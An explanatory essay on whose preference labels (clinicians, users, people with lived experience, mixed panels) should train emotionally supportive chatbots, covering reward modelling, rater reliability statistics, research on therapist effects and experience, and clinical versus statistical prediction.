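# Who should supply preference labels for emotionally supportive AI: clinicians, users or others

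## What preference labels are and what raters are asked to judge

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one chatbot reply is better than another, or a score that can be used to compare replies. Developers use these labels to train chatbots to produce replies that raters favour, and to test whether a new version improves on the old one. The rater can be a clinician, a user, a layperson or another language model. The choice of rater may matter little for questions with checkable answers, but emotional support has few of these, so developers have to decide whose judgment to use.

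Suppose a user writes: "I've mostly stopped seeing my friends. You're just easier to talk to." Reply A tells the user that this makes sense, that talking without fear of judgment is a relief, and that they are welcome any time. Reply B offers the same validation, then asks whether there is one friend the user misses.

A rater could reasonably pick Reply A because the user did not ask for advice, and someone who has withdrawn out of shame may hear the question about a friend as a reproach and close the chat. Another rater could just as reasonably pick Reply B, reasoning that losing touch with friends is a common sign of depression and that Reply A makes the loss sound sensible. Both raters have to guess whether the friends were unkind, how long this has gone on and who else the user has.

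The user's reason is at least an ordinary one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people what they would expect from sharing a recent emotional experience with a human or with an AI. On average, people expected the human to be more supportive (by 0.43 standard deviations) but also more judgmental (by 0.71). The human was a stranger, so the finding applies only loosely to friends.

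### From a comparison to a chatbot's behaviour

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to train a chatbot on preference labels. Developers start with a model already trained to imitate good replies written by people. Raters then compare pairs of replies to the same message. The developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons to give preferred replies higher scores. This reward model can score replies that no human has rated. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often.

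The fitting step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two replies. If the rewards are equal, the probability that a rater prefers Reply A is 50%. If 75 of 100 raters prefer Reply A, the reward gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1. If 90 do, the gap is about 2.2.

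The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding ten to both leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons can show that Reply A beats Reply B but not that either is good. If both replies miss a hint of suicidal thinking, comparing them will not reveal it. Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same gap. A 75% share for Reply A could mean that all the raters lean mildly toward it, or that three quarters are quite certain it is better and the rest are quite certain Reply B is. The reward model learns a gap of 1.1 in both cases.

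Training on the rewards then magnifies the gap. Liu and colleagues explain that a chatbot trained only to maximise reward may drift far from its starting point and exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting, weighted by a number τ. For the chatbot that best meets this objective, the odds of giving Reply A rather than Reply B equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/τ). With a gap of 1.1 and τ = 1, training triples the odds. With τ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 59,000. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still turn a three-to-one split among raters into a chatbot that almost always gives the preferred reply.

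The mix of raters therefore affects which replies the chatbot learns to favour. In an invented example, 75% of users prefer Reply A and 75% of clinicians prefer Reply B. If the pool has equal numbers of each, the labels split evenly, the reward gap is zero, and the chatbot keeps whatever tendency it had before. With the same preferences but four users for every clinician, 65% of the labels favour Reply A and the reward gap is about 0.6 in its favour.

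### Three things a label can report

Studies ask raters very different questions. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 medical doctors rated how safe or unsafe a reply was "from a mental health perspective" on a slider from 1 to 10. The therapists in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) judged whether an answer was acceptable from a professional perspective and, separately, whether it was encouraging and supportive. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored each reply on eight factors, including empathy, correctness, the severity of any harm and how clear the reply was about the limits of an AI. A dataset might later record any of these judgments only as "better" or "worse".

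Whatever the wording of the rating question, a label can mean that a reply pleases, that it meets a professional standard, or that it leaves the person better off. These often go together, but in the running example a reply may well do some of them and not others.

The easiest judgment to collect is whether a reply pleases the user, since users can give a thumbs-up as they go, but it is less clear what a thumbs-up measures. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to talk to a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute chat. Among those who got the AI, people who had asked for one rated its empathy higher than people who had wanted a human. When a language model scored the empathy in the AI's messages, there was no difference between the two groups. The ratings therefore partly reflect what people wanted beforehand.

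The chat also changed what people wanted afterwards. About 70% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for the next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal. The preferences of the user in the example may already have shifted this way, and their approval of Reply A would be another sign of it.

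Under a professional standard, raters instead judge whether the reply does what a competent helper should do. Parks, Travers and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, point out that a supportive chatbot usually has no single right answer, so evaluators need a rubric, meaning written criteria for what to look for and how to score it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains a case very close to the running example, in which a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, ChatGPT thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what other people give and should not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. OpenAI's written guidelines treat exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships as a warning sign.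 Raters applying that standard would probably prefer Reply B.

Standards like this cover features that a general impression can miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, sort the behaviours in supportive replies into soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what caused the trouble or who is in the wrong). Reply A soothes and endorses. Reply B also soothes, but its question leaves room for a different view. Across 8,930 replies by one language model, the correlation between soothing and endorsing was only 0.04, so the warmth of a reply barely predicts how far it endorses. Chi and colleagues note that endorsement can be right, for instance when someone has suffered unfair treatment, and that their study did not follow anyone to see whether it did harm.

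When raters compare two replies, they cannot observe whether the person will end up better off. That depends on what happens over the following weeks and on what would have happened after the other reply. A clinician who picks Reply B because it will help is making a forecast, as is a user who picks Reply A for the same reason, although the user at least knows how they feel today. Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, observe that clinicians and other users judge success by changes in symptoms, functioning and safety over time. But half of the 135 papers they reviewed on language technology for mental health relied only on automatic measures such as accuracy or overlap with a reference text, and more than half had no human evaluation.

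### Whose judgment

The most common proposal is to ask licensed clinicians. They have learned to recognise risk, know which well-meant replies tend to backfire, and must answer to professional standards. OpenAI, for example, drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. Parks and colleagues agree that experts offer depth that others lack, but warn that expert rating is expensive and can be inconsistent.

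Others would ask the users. Only the user knows whether the friends in the example were worth keeping and whether Reply B felt caring or dismissive. Parks and colleagues, who work for a company that sells this kind of chatbot, want users to rate conversations too, because professionals playing patients will not think of all the ways real patients phrase things or misread a reply. There are also far more users than clinicians.

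A related proposal is to have people with lived experience of a mental health condition rate conversations, whether or not the conversations are their own. Someone who has come through a period of withdrawal may remember what got them out of it, which a user still in one cannot. Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* that developers release chatbots so fast that they often overlook the priorities of people with lived experience, which can lead to harms such as inadequate crisis support. Relying on these raters can also introduce bias, because people who recovered are easier to recruit than people who did not.

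Mixed panels are meant to catch problems that a single group would miss. The US National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2025) is developing chatbot benchmarks with academic psychiatrists and plans to involve peers, family members, clinicians and researchers. A panel still needs a rule for combining its votes, and the arithmetic above shows how much the result can depend on each group's share of the panel.

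One could also choose raters by track record rather than by title. A licence certifies that someone has completed training, but it is weaker evidence that they judge replies correctly, which one could in principle check directly. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety evaluation of chatbots for adolescents, took a step in this direction. More than 100 clinicians applied, and the team interviewed 19 and hired seven after a paid trial in which they drafted test scenarios and reviewed each other's. Five more joined through earlier collaborations. The trial assessed the quality of their scenario work, but not how their own clients had fared or whether they could predict which replies help.

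### Reliability and validity

Comparing these candidates requires two ideas from psychological measurement. Reliability is how consistently different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, score the same reply. Validity is how well the label measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Researchers usually measure the reliability of numerical scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. The rest comes from differences between raters and from noise. An ICC of 1 means that raters agree completely. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

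*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) shows why the choice between versions of the ICC matters when some raters are harsher than others. Suppose one rater gives three replies scores of 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The raters agree completely on the order and spacing, so the "consistency" ICC is 1. The "absolute agreement" ICC is 0.67 because it treats the constant one-point difference as disagreement. This difference is often harmless for preference labels, because a harsh rater who compares Reply A with Reply B marks both down equally. But it distorts the comparison when a developer takes the score for Reply A from one rater and the score for Reply B from another.

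For categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", researchers correct for chance agreement. Two raters who each mark 90% of replies as safe would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if they chose at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. If the two raters actually agree on 85% of replies, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. Krippendorff advises drawing no conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

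Averaging several raters cancels some of the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a pooled single-rater ICC of 0.269. For the average of all three, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.525, which matches the figure the researchers report. Reaching 0.75 would require nine such psychiatrists to rate every reply. The formula assumes that the raters are all trying to measure the same thing and that their errors are independent. If half of them reward comfort and half reward encouragement to see friends, a larger panel gives a more stable average of two different standards, which may match neither.

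Checking the validity of ratings means comparing them with something outside the ratings, usually the person's later wellbeing. Much of the research measures this with one of two questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine scored items on how often, over the past two weeks, a person has had symptoms of depression such as low mood, poor sleep or thoughts of self-harm. Each item scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the usual threshold for probable depression. The OQ-45, which therapists use to follow clients from session to session, has 45 items and a total of 0 to 180, where higher means worse. It covers relationships and work or study as well as symptoms, and researchers commonly treat a change of 14 points as too large to be measurement error. In the running example, the choice of questionnaire could determine whether the user appears to have improved. None of the PHQ-9's scored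 items covers friendships, so a user who feels calmer but sees nobody might appear better. The OQ-45 is more likely to register the loss of contact. Both rely on self-report, and Jafari and colleagues note that clinicians rarely treat a measure like the PHQ-9 as definitive on its own.

Reliability limits validity, since a label that is mostly noise cannot track anything closely. TIBCO's *Reliability and Item Analysis Introductory Overview*, a manual for statistical software, states that the correlation two measures would have without measurement error equals their observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Because the error-free correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of that product. Even against a perfectly measured outcome, a label's observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the label's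 own reliability.

If one psychiatrist's ratings have a reliability of 0.269, they can correlate with the outcome at 0.52 at most. For the average of three psychiatrists, the limit is 0.72. These limits are somewhat higher if the same psychiatrist rates every reply, because constant harshness doesn't lower the correlation. The actual correlation could still be zero. If a hundred users all enjoyed Reply A, their combined label would be almost perfectly reliable and its limit would be near 1, even if Reply A helped no one. Errors in the outcome questionnaire lower the limit further. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, the limit for one psychiatrist falls from 0.52 to 0.48.

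## Which therapists get better results, and whether experience helps

For a developer paying clinicians to choose between Reply A and Reply B, the obvious choice is clinicians whose own clients get better. Client outcomes are hard to find out, so a licence and years in practice tend to be used instead. Whether they are good substitutes depends on how much therapists' results differ, and on whether the differences are related to experience or training.

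### Estimating how much therapists differ

Comparing therapists' raw averages would overstate the differences between them. A therapist with ten clients will have a good or bad average partly by luck, and another may look weak because the clinic sends them its most distressed clients. Researchers deal with the luck by using a multilevel model, which treats clients as nested in therapists. In its simplest form:

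improvement of client i with therapist j = overall average + u(j) + e(ij)

Here u(j) is how far the clients of therapist j tend to depart from the overall average, and e(ij) is everything else that affected this client's score, including their circumstances, events during treatment and errors in the questionnaire. The model estimates the variance of each term, allowing for the spread that chance alone would produce between small caseloads. The therapist effect is then

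variance of u / (variance of u + variance of e)

This is the intraclass correlation again, with therapists in place of replies and clients in place of raters. Most researchers also adjust for clients' initial severity, so that therapists with harder caseloads do not look worse than they are. This corrects only for measured differences, so the estimates are most trustworthy when clients are assigned to therapists more or less at random.

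*A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) covered 20 studies published between 2012 and 2016. The studies' estimates of how much of the variation in patients' outcomes was attributable to therapists ranged from 0.2% to 29%, with a weighted average of about 5%. The 29% came from a trial with only ten therapists, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left one of them out. Studies with more therapists tended to find smaller effects (a rank correlation of −0.67), and Johns and colleagues suspect that researchers with small samples over-report large effects. The best estimate may therefore be somewhat below 5%, although *Estimating variability in outcomes attributable to therapists* (2005), a large earlier study, also found about 5% among roughly 581 therapists and 6,146 patients.

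How much the therapist matters also depends on the setting. Therapists accounted for around 3% of the variation in outcomes at university counselling centres, where problems are often milder, against 4–5% in primary care and 12–15% in two small studies of specialist services. Treatment length seems to matter even more. One British study that Johns and colleagues describe found that therapists accounted for 2% of the variation among patients who had two sessions and 40% among those who had twenty or more. Patients who stay for twenty sessions are an unusual group, so some of that gap may be due to selection. But differences between therapists could plausibly accumulate over a long treatment, whereas a preference label usually concerns a single reply.

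### What a 5% effect means

A therapist share of 5% of the variation in client outcomes is of little use for predicting how one client will do, but it would matter to a clinic with a few hundred clients a year. If the standard deviation of client outcomes is 1, the standard deviation between therapists is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. If outcomes are also normally distributed, about 59% of clients whose therapist is one standard deviation above average will improve more than the typical client, compared with about 41% of clients whose therapist is one standard deviation below average.

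The differences look larger in comparisons of the best and worst therapists. In *Predicting treatment success and failure* (2025), therapists in the top quarter had achieved about as much by the second session as those in the bottom quarter had by the tenth. Luck can explain part of a gap like this, because chance affects the results used to rank therapists.

How many clients would it take to tell a good therapist from a lucky one? The Spearman–Brown formula gives the answer if each client counts as one noisy rating of the therapist. Solved for the number of clients k needed to reach a reliability R with a therapist effect r, it reads

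k = [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − r) / r]

For a reliability of 0.8 and an effect of 5%, k is 4 × 19, or 76 clients. The number is very sensitive to the size of the effect:

| Therapist effect | Clients who beat the typical improvement, with a therapist one standard deviation above / below average | Reliability of a therapist's average over 47 clients | Clients needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
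| 1% | 54% / 46% | 0.32 | 396 |
| 5% | 59% / 41% | 0.71 | 76 |
| 10% | 63% / 37% | 0.84 | 36 |

The third column uses 47 because the studies that Johns and colleagues reviewed averaged 47 patients per therapist. So even research datasets often have too few patients per therapist for a developer to pick out individual therapists. Each of the 76 clients would also need a questionnaire score from the start and end of treatment, and the therapists in the pool would need broadly comparable clients. A therapist in private practice who has never collected such scores cannot supply a track record, however good they are.

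### Whether therapists improve with experience

If experience reliably improved results, a developer could hire by seniority and would not need the 76 clients. Stein and Lambert's 1995 meta-analysis gave this some support, finding that therapists with more experience had modestly better outcomes and fewer dropouts. But its within-study comparisons were between trainees and qualified staff at a single point in time, and the two groups may differ in much besides experience. For example, if less suitable trainees leave the profession, the therapists who remain would get better results on average than beginners, even if nobody had improved with experience.

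To avoid this problem, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues followed the same therapists over time in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016). They used 18 years of records from the counselling centre of a large American university, where clients filled in the OQ-45 before every session. The 6,591 clients, seen by 170 therapists, had all started with scores in the clinical range and attended at least three sessions. The centre mostly assigned clients to whichever therapist had a free slot, which is fairly close to random. The records covered an average of 4.7 years per therapist, and almost 18 years for the longest-serving one.

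The therapy seems to have gone well. The average client's score on the OQ-45 fell by 17 points, or 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. Therapists accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much clients improved. With each additional year of a therapist's experience, the average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a point. Goldberg and colleagues translate this into one fewer success per 148 clients for each year. Improvement also shrank by 0.002 standard deviations for each additional client a therapist had seen.

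A decline this small hardly matters. The more important result is that the confidence interval, from −0.021 to −0.004 per year, excludes an average improvement. The study was precise enough to detect a gain of about 0.011 a year, which over ten years would take a therapist from average to one standard deviation above average for this centre.

The decline remained after Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for the client's initial severity, the length of treatment, the therapist's age and earlier training, and the size of the caseload. It also remained when they dropped therapists with less than a year of data. They could not fully separate the effect of experience from changes at the centre over time. If its students became harder to help over those 18 years in ways that the OQ-45 misses at intake, the therapists would appear to get worse. That could hide a small improvement, though it is not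 obvious why it would hide a large one.

Individual therapists' trends also differed from the average. When Goldberg and colleagues fitted a separate trend line for each of the 170 therapists, 67 (39%) of the lines sloped upward. This figure may overstate how many improved, because many of these therapists had under twenty clients, and a line through so few points can slope upward by chance. The multilevel model allows for this noise, and its estimate of how much the yearly trends vary implies that closer to a quarter of therapists truly improved. Neither a therapist's age nor how long ago they began their training predicted whose results would rise.

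Experience was associated with one better result. The odds that a client would leave after only one or two sessions fell by about 2% with each year of a therapist's experience, or 17% over a decade. The evidence for this was weaker when Goldberg and colleagues measured experience by number of clients instead of years. The original article described the coding of this outcome backwards. It said that early leavers were coded as 0 and everyone else as 1, which would make the published coefficient mean that early departures became more common with experience. *Correction to Goldberg et al. (2016)* (2023) reverses that description and leaves the results unchanged.

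Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis at a German university outpatient clinic with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients. They measured experience in both days and patients, and found that it had largely no association with symptom change, response, remission or early termination. The slight decline may therefore be particular to the American centre, but the lack of improvement appeared in both health systems. They also found preliminary evidence that more experienced therapists reached the same results in fewer sessions. If that holds, comparing only final scores would miss a benefit of experience.

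A 2026 study by Zumbul and Kivlighan, described by the psychologist Daryl Chow, did link more experience to better results. They analysed 192 clients of 45 doctoral trainees and measured experience in hours of supervised client contact rather than years. More hours went with less client distress (d = 0.31). But a trainee's hours also accumulate during each client's treatment, which averaged 60 sessions, so part of the association could simply be clients improving as therapy goes on. Chow notes that the benefit did not seem to carry over to clients the trainee saw later, as one would normally expect if the trainee had learned from experience. The trainees also had weekly supervision based on recordings of their sessions, so their results are a poor guide to what therapists learn from ordinary practice.

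### Guidance in writing

Most of this research concerns in-person therapy. Guided internet treatment is closer to a chatbot, because the client works through a structured programme and a therapist sends written feedback. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2026) covers three German trials of the same programme for depression, with 4,589 clients and 71 therapist places in total. Therapists accounted for between 0.2% and 0.7% of the variation in symptom change. The typical difference between the clients of two randomly chosen therapists in the same trial would be between 0.12 and 0.28 points on the PHQ-9.

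Again, more experienced therapists did not get better results. Heinrich and colleagues could count therapists' earlier clients in two of the trials. In one, the number of earlier clients was not associated with symptom change. In the other, clients improved by 0.58 PHQ-9 points less for every 100 clients their therapist had already treated. This is not trivial, since the average therapist's clients in that trial improved by only three or four points, but I would be cautious about it because the other trial did not show the same effect.

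Who writes the message may still matter, because the therapists had limited room to be unusually good or bad. They worked from semi-standardised blocks of text, followed a manual and shared a supervisor. Even so, in the two trials with data on message length, differences between therapists accounted for 48% and 61% of its variation. Longer feedback was associated with fewer clients dropping out, but not with greater symptom improvement. The link with dropout may be due more to the clients than the therapists, since motivated clients write more and give the therapist more to answer.

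In routine care the differences are a little larger. Feliciano, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression*, examined 8,145 clients of 44 therapists. Differences between therapists accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in symptom change, 2.3% of the variation in treatment completion and 1.4% of the variation in client satisfaction. Using the 1.5% figure, the formula above gives about 263 clients per therapist to identify good therapists with a reliability of 0.8. Internet therapists can see that many, but the gain from finding the best ones would be small.

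### Feedback and deliberate practice

Therapists' results may stay flat with experience because they rarely find out whether a particular choice was right. A client who improves might have improved anyway, and clients who stop coming seldom explain why. Therapists also tend to overrate their own effectiveness and miss clients who are getting worse, so they could repeat a mistake for years while growing more confident in it.

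Deliberate practice, an idea from research on musicians and athletes, means working on a specific weakness with a coach, getting immediate feedback, and repeating the exercise outside the performance itself. Goldberg and other researchers studied 153 therapists and 5,128 clients over seven years at a Canadian agency that combined deliberate practice with routine tracking of client outcomes. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency's results improved by 0.035 standard deviations a year, or about 0.25 over the whole period. Results at the university centre declined at roughly a third of that rate.

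Lagerberg and colleagues point out that the agency study had no control group and that nobody can tell whether the tracking or the practice was responsible for the improvement. Therapists at the university centre could see their clients' OQ-45 scores in real time and use them as they liked, but their results did not improve, so access to the scores is probably not enough. The comparison is rough, though, because the two organisations differed in many other ways. *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024), a case study in the English health service, also concludes that tailored feedback based on deliberate practice is a feasible way to improve patients' outcomes and narrow the gaps between practitioners.

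The more controlled evidence is weaker. Lagerberg and colleagues randomly assigned 37 Swedish therapists to an eight-week online course in deliberate practice or to a waiting list. The therapists on the course took turns playing client and therapist in short scenes, gave each other feedback and tried again. Both groups' real clients rated the alliance, meaning their bond with the therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. The course produced no gain. Ratings fell in the trained group and rose on the waiting list, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The results of this pilot are inconclusive, since it collected only 64 ratings after the course and the feedback came from peers instead of an expert.

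Studies of what therapists do on their own initiative to improve also give little evidence that it works. *The role of deliberate practice* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that differences between therapists explained 5.1% of the variation in client outcomes among 69 therapists. In a subsample of 17, those who reported spending more time on improving their skills had better results. Lagerberg and colleagues estimated that this time explained only 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, and they cite a later study that failed to reproduce the finding. It seems plausible that structured feedback helps therapists improve, but the evidence so far comes mainly from one agency.

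### Training, licences and interpersonal skill

The classic study of whether professional training improves results is Strupp and Hadley (1979). It compared experienced psychotherapists with college professors who had no training in therapy but were chosen because they were known to be warm and easy to talk to. The clients were male students with problems such as anxiety and depression. On average, the professors' clients improved as much as the therapists' did. But each group had only about 15 clients, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for the therapists. Given this and how the professors were chosen, the study is better evidence that some untrained people can help distressed students than that training adds nothing.

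Later trials tested lay counsellors with far more clients. In India, Patel, Weobong and colleagues (2017), in *The Healthy Activity Programme*, briefly trained people with no professional mental health background to deliver a treatment for severe depression. Patients who received it alongside enhanced usual care did better than those who received enhanced usual care alone. This shows that lay counsellors can help, but the trial didn't compare them with professionals. Singla and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in North America, in *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*. Nurses, midwives and doulas with no previous experience of psychotherapy delivered the same short treatment as specialists, and their results were not meaningfully worse. The counsellors in both trials were trained and supervised in one structured method. They lacked the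 long general education behind a licence, which may not be necessary for this kind of treatment.

Comparisons among professionals support the same conclusion. In *Estimating variability in outcomes attributable to therapists*, neither experience nor type of professional degree accounted for much of the difference between therapists. *Differences among trainees in client outcomes associated with the phase model* reports that literature reviews have found little evidence that training improves results. Many of the studies of trainees were small and looked only at short-term outcomes, so they could have missed a benefit.

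How a therapist responds to a difficult client does predict results, at least in some studies. In *Therapist Effects*, Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009) had 25 therapists watch eight short films in which actors re-enacted tense moments from real therapy. One client is angry and insists that the therapist cannot help. Another has withdrawn and does not know what to talk about. At set points the therapists had to answer aloud, as if the client were in the room, and the researchers recorded their first, unrehearsed responses. Two clinicians with doctorates then rated the recordings for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and hopefulness.

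Therapists with higher skill scores had clients who improved faster on the OQ-45, with a correlation of 0.47. Sex, theoretical orientation and the share of working time spent on therapy did not predict client improvement. Older therapists had better results, but age was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis included the skill scores. The therapists' own ratings of their social skills did not predict improvement either, so a developer could not get the same information from a self-rating questionnaire.

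A correlation of 0.47 is high for this field, but it comes from only 24 therapists, after Anderson and colleagues removed one with unusually poor results. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.73. Most of the client data predated the test, so the scores matched past results more than they predicted future ones. The correlation also concerns differences between therapists, which account for a small part of the variation in client outcomes. Squaring 0.47 gives 22%, and 22% of a 5% therapist effect is about 1% of the total.

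In a randomised trial, *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*, Anderson, Crowley and colleagues (2015) tested the effects of skill and training separately. They recruited doctoral students in psychology and in unrelated subjects such as history and biology. Using the film test and measures of sociability, they selected people with high or low interpersonal skill from both groups, and each saw clients for seven sessions. Clients of the highly skilled students improved more, and the difference was still there three months later. Whether the student had studied psychology made little difference. The trial had only 23 student therapists, and the trained ones were still early in their careers, so it provides little evidence about what a decade of practice adds. Whether a test predicts outcomes also depends on what it measures. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy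 in routine psychiatric care*, Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024) had experts rate therapists' technical competence in role-plays, and the scores did not predict patients' outcomes.

### From treating clients to judging replies

These studies concern how well people do therapy, which is a different job from rating replies. A therapist has to come up with a reply, say it in the right tone, notice how the person reacts and recover if they react badly. If a therapist asks the user in the running example about a missed friend and sees them flinch, the therapist can apologise and try something else. A rater only has to pick the better of two written replies, without seeing the user's reaction. Someone might rate replies well but be a mediocre therapist, or get excellent results as a therapist through a warmth that they cannot recognise in text. None of the studies measured both abilities in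 the same people.

Therapists' judgment of which responses help is probably related to their results with clients. If years of practice improved that judgment, therapists would presumably use it with their own clients and get better results, but in the American and German data their results do not improve with experience. It is possible that judgment improves while energy or patience declines, but the two effects would have to cancel out by coincidence. A developer who pays extra for seniority is assuming that they do.

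The dropout results suggest a more worrying possibility, that practice may teach therapists how to keep clients coming more than how to make them better. Therapists can see whether a client comes back next week, but not how the client would have done with a different response. This would fit the pattern at the university centre, where experienced therapists lost fewer clients early on but did not improve their clients' outcomes. A rater who had learned the same lesson might lean toward Reply A, because a user who feels welcome will return. This is speculative, and keeping someone in treatment is often necessary for helping them, but a user's return to a chatbot is a much more ambiguous sign that they are being helped.

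Seniority might matter for some judgments that these studies could not test. Rare events, such as a client hinting at a suicide plan or describing the first signs of psychosis, barely affect an average symptom score. The German internet trials excluded people with elevated suicidality or a history of psychosis. A clinician who has seen fifty such cases may well spot what a newcomer misses, and the finding that average outcomes don't improve with experience is no evidence against that. The case against seniority is therefore stronger for everyday support, like the conversation about friends, than for recognizing danger.

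None of this shows that clinicians judge replies badly. The best evidence that they can judge them well comes from a 2009 study by Anderson and colleagues. Its two raters did not know whose recordings they were hearing or how the clients had fared, but their scores for a few short replies tracked which therapists' clients improved. That is close to what a developer wants from a label. The conditions were favourable, however. The raters had a manual and two days of practice together, and each therapist's score was an average over ten items and eight replies. The raters could also hear tone of voice, which a chatbot's text lacks. Both were research clinicians with doctorates, and one had written the manual, so the study cannot show whether their success came from clinical training or from the manual, which a careful layperson could also have learned to use.

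## How clinicians' predictions compare with formulas

A rater who picks one reply over another because it will do the user more good is making a forecast, and will probably never find out whether it was right. Researchers have been checking professionals' forecasts since the 1920s, usually on coarser questions, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The outcomes eventually became known, so researchers could count how often the professionals were right and whether a simple formula would have done better.

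### Meehl's question

The American psychologist and therapist Paul Meehl gave this comparison its standard form in a 1954 book. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), he asked which of two ways of combining psychological data gives better predictions. Clinicians usually read the file, perhaps interview the person, and form an overall judgment in their heads. A formula combines the data by a fixed rule, such as adding up points. The formula can use data that only a clinician could supply, such as an interviewer's impression that a patient is hostile, entered as a number.

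Meehl found 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly one counts. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one. In one of these studies, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. For each student they had an interview, an eight-page form and a battery of tests. A clerk put only the student's school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. The clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. The differences could be due to chance, but the counsellors' extra information did not visibly improve their predictions.

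Another study in the book is closer to rating replies. Skilled judges read material from clients' first interviews and rated specific factors. A crude index built from these ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. The same judges' direct predictions of which clients would make progress had no validity, and the judges did not agree with each other. Apparently they could recognize the relevant factors but could not weigh them. If that holds for chatbot replies, a developer might do better to ask raters specific questions, such as whether a reply endorses the user's account or mentions other people, and combine the answers by formula, than to ask which reply is better. But this was one small study, and someone would still have to find out which features matter.

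Later reviews could draw on many more studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The advantage of formulas did not depend on how experienced the clinicians were. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies, all of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the most stringent set of comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate, though this varied with what the practitioners were predicting and how much information they had.

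These advantages are modest. They are also relative, so a tie can mean the clinician and the formula both did well or both did badly.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result depends on a setup with few possible outcomes, machine-readable data and success measured by average accuracy. A rule that fits past cases well on average is hard to beat by that standard. Choosing between two replies meets these conditions, since the developer also cares about the average over many conversations. But to build a formula for which reply helps, a developer would need many replies with known effects on the people who received them, and developers collect preference labels largely because they have no such record. The research is therefore a reason to expect less of clinicians' unaided forecasts, but it does not provide a ready-made replacement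 for clinicians.

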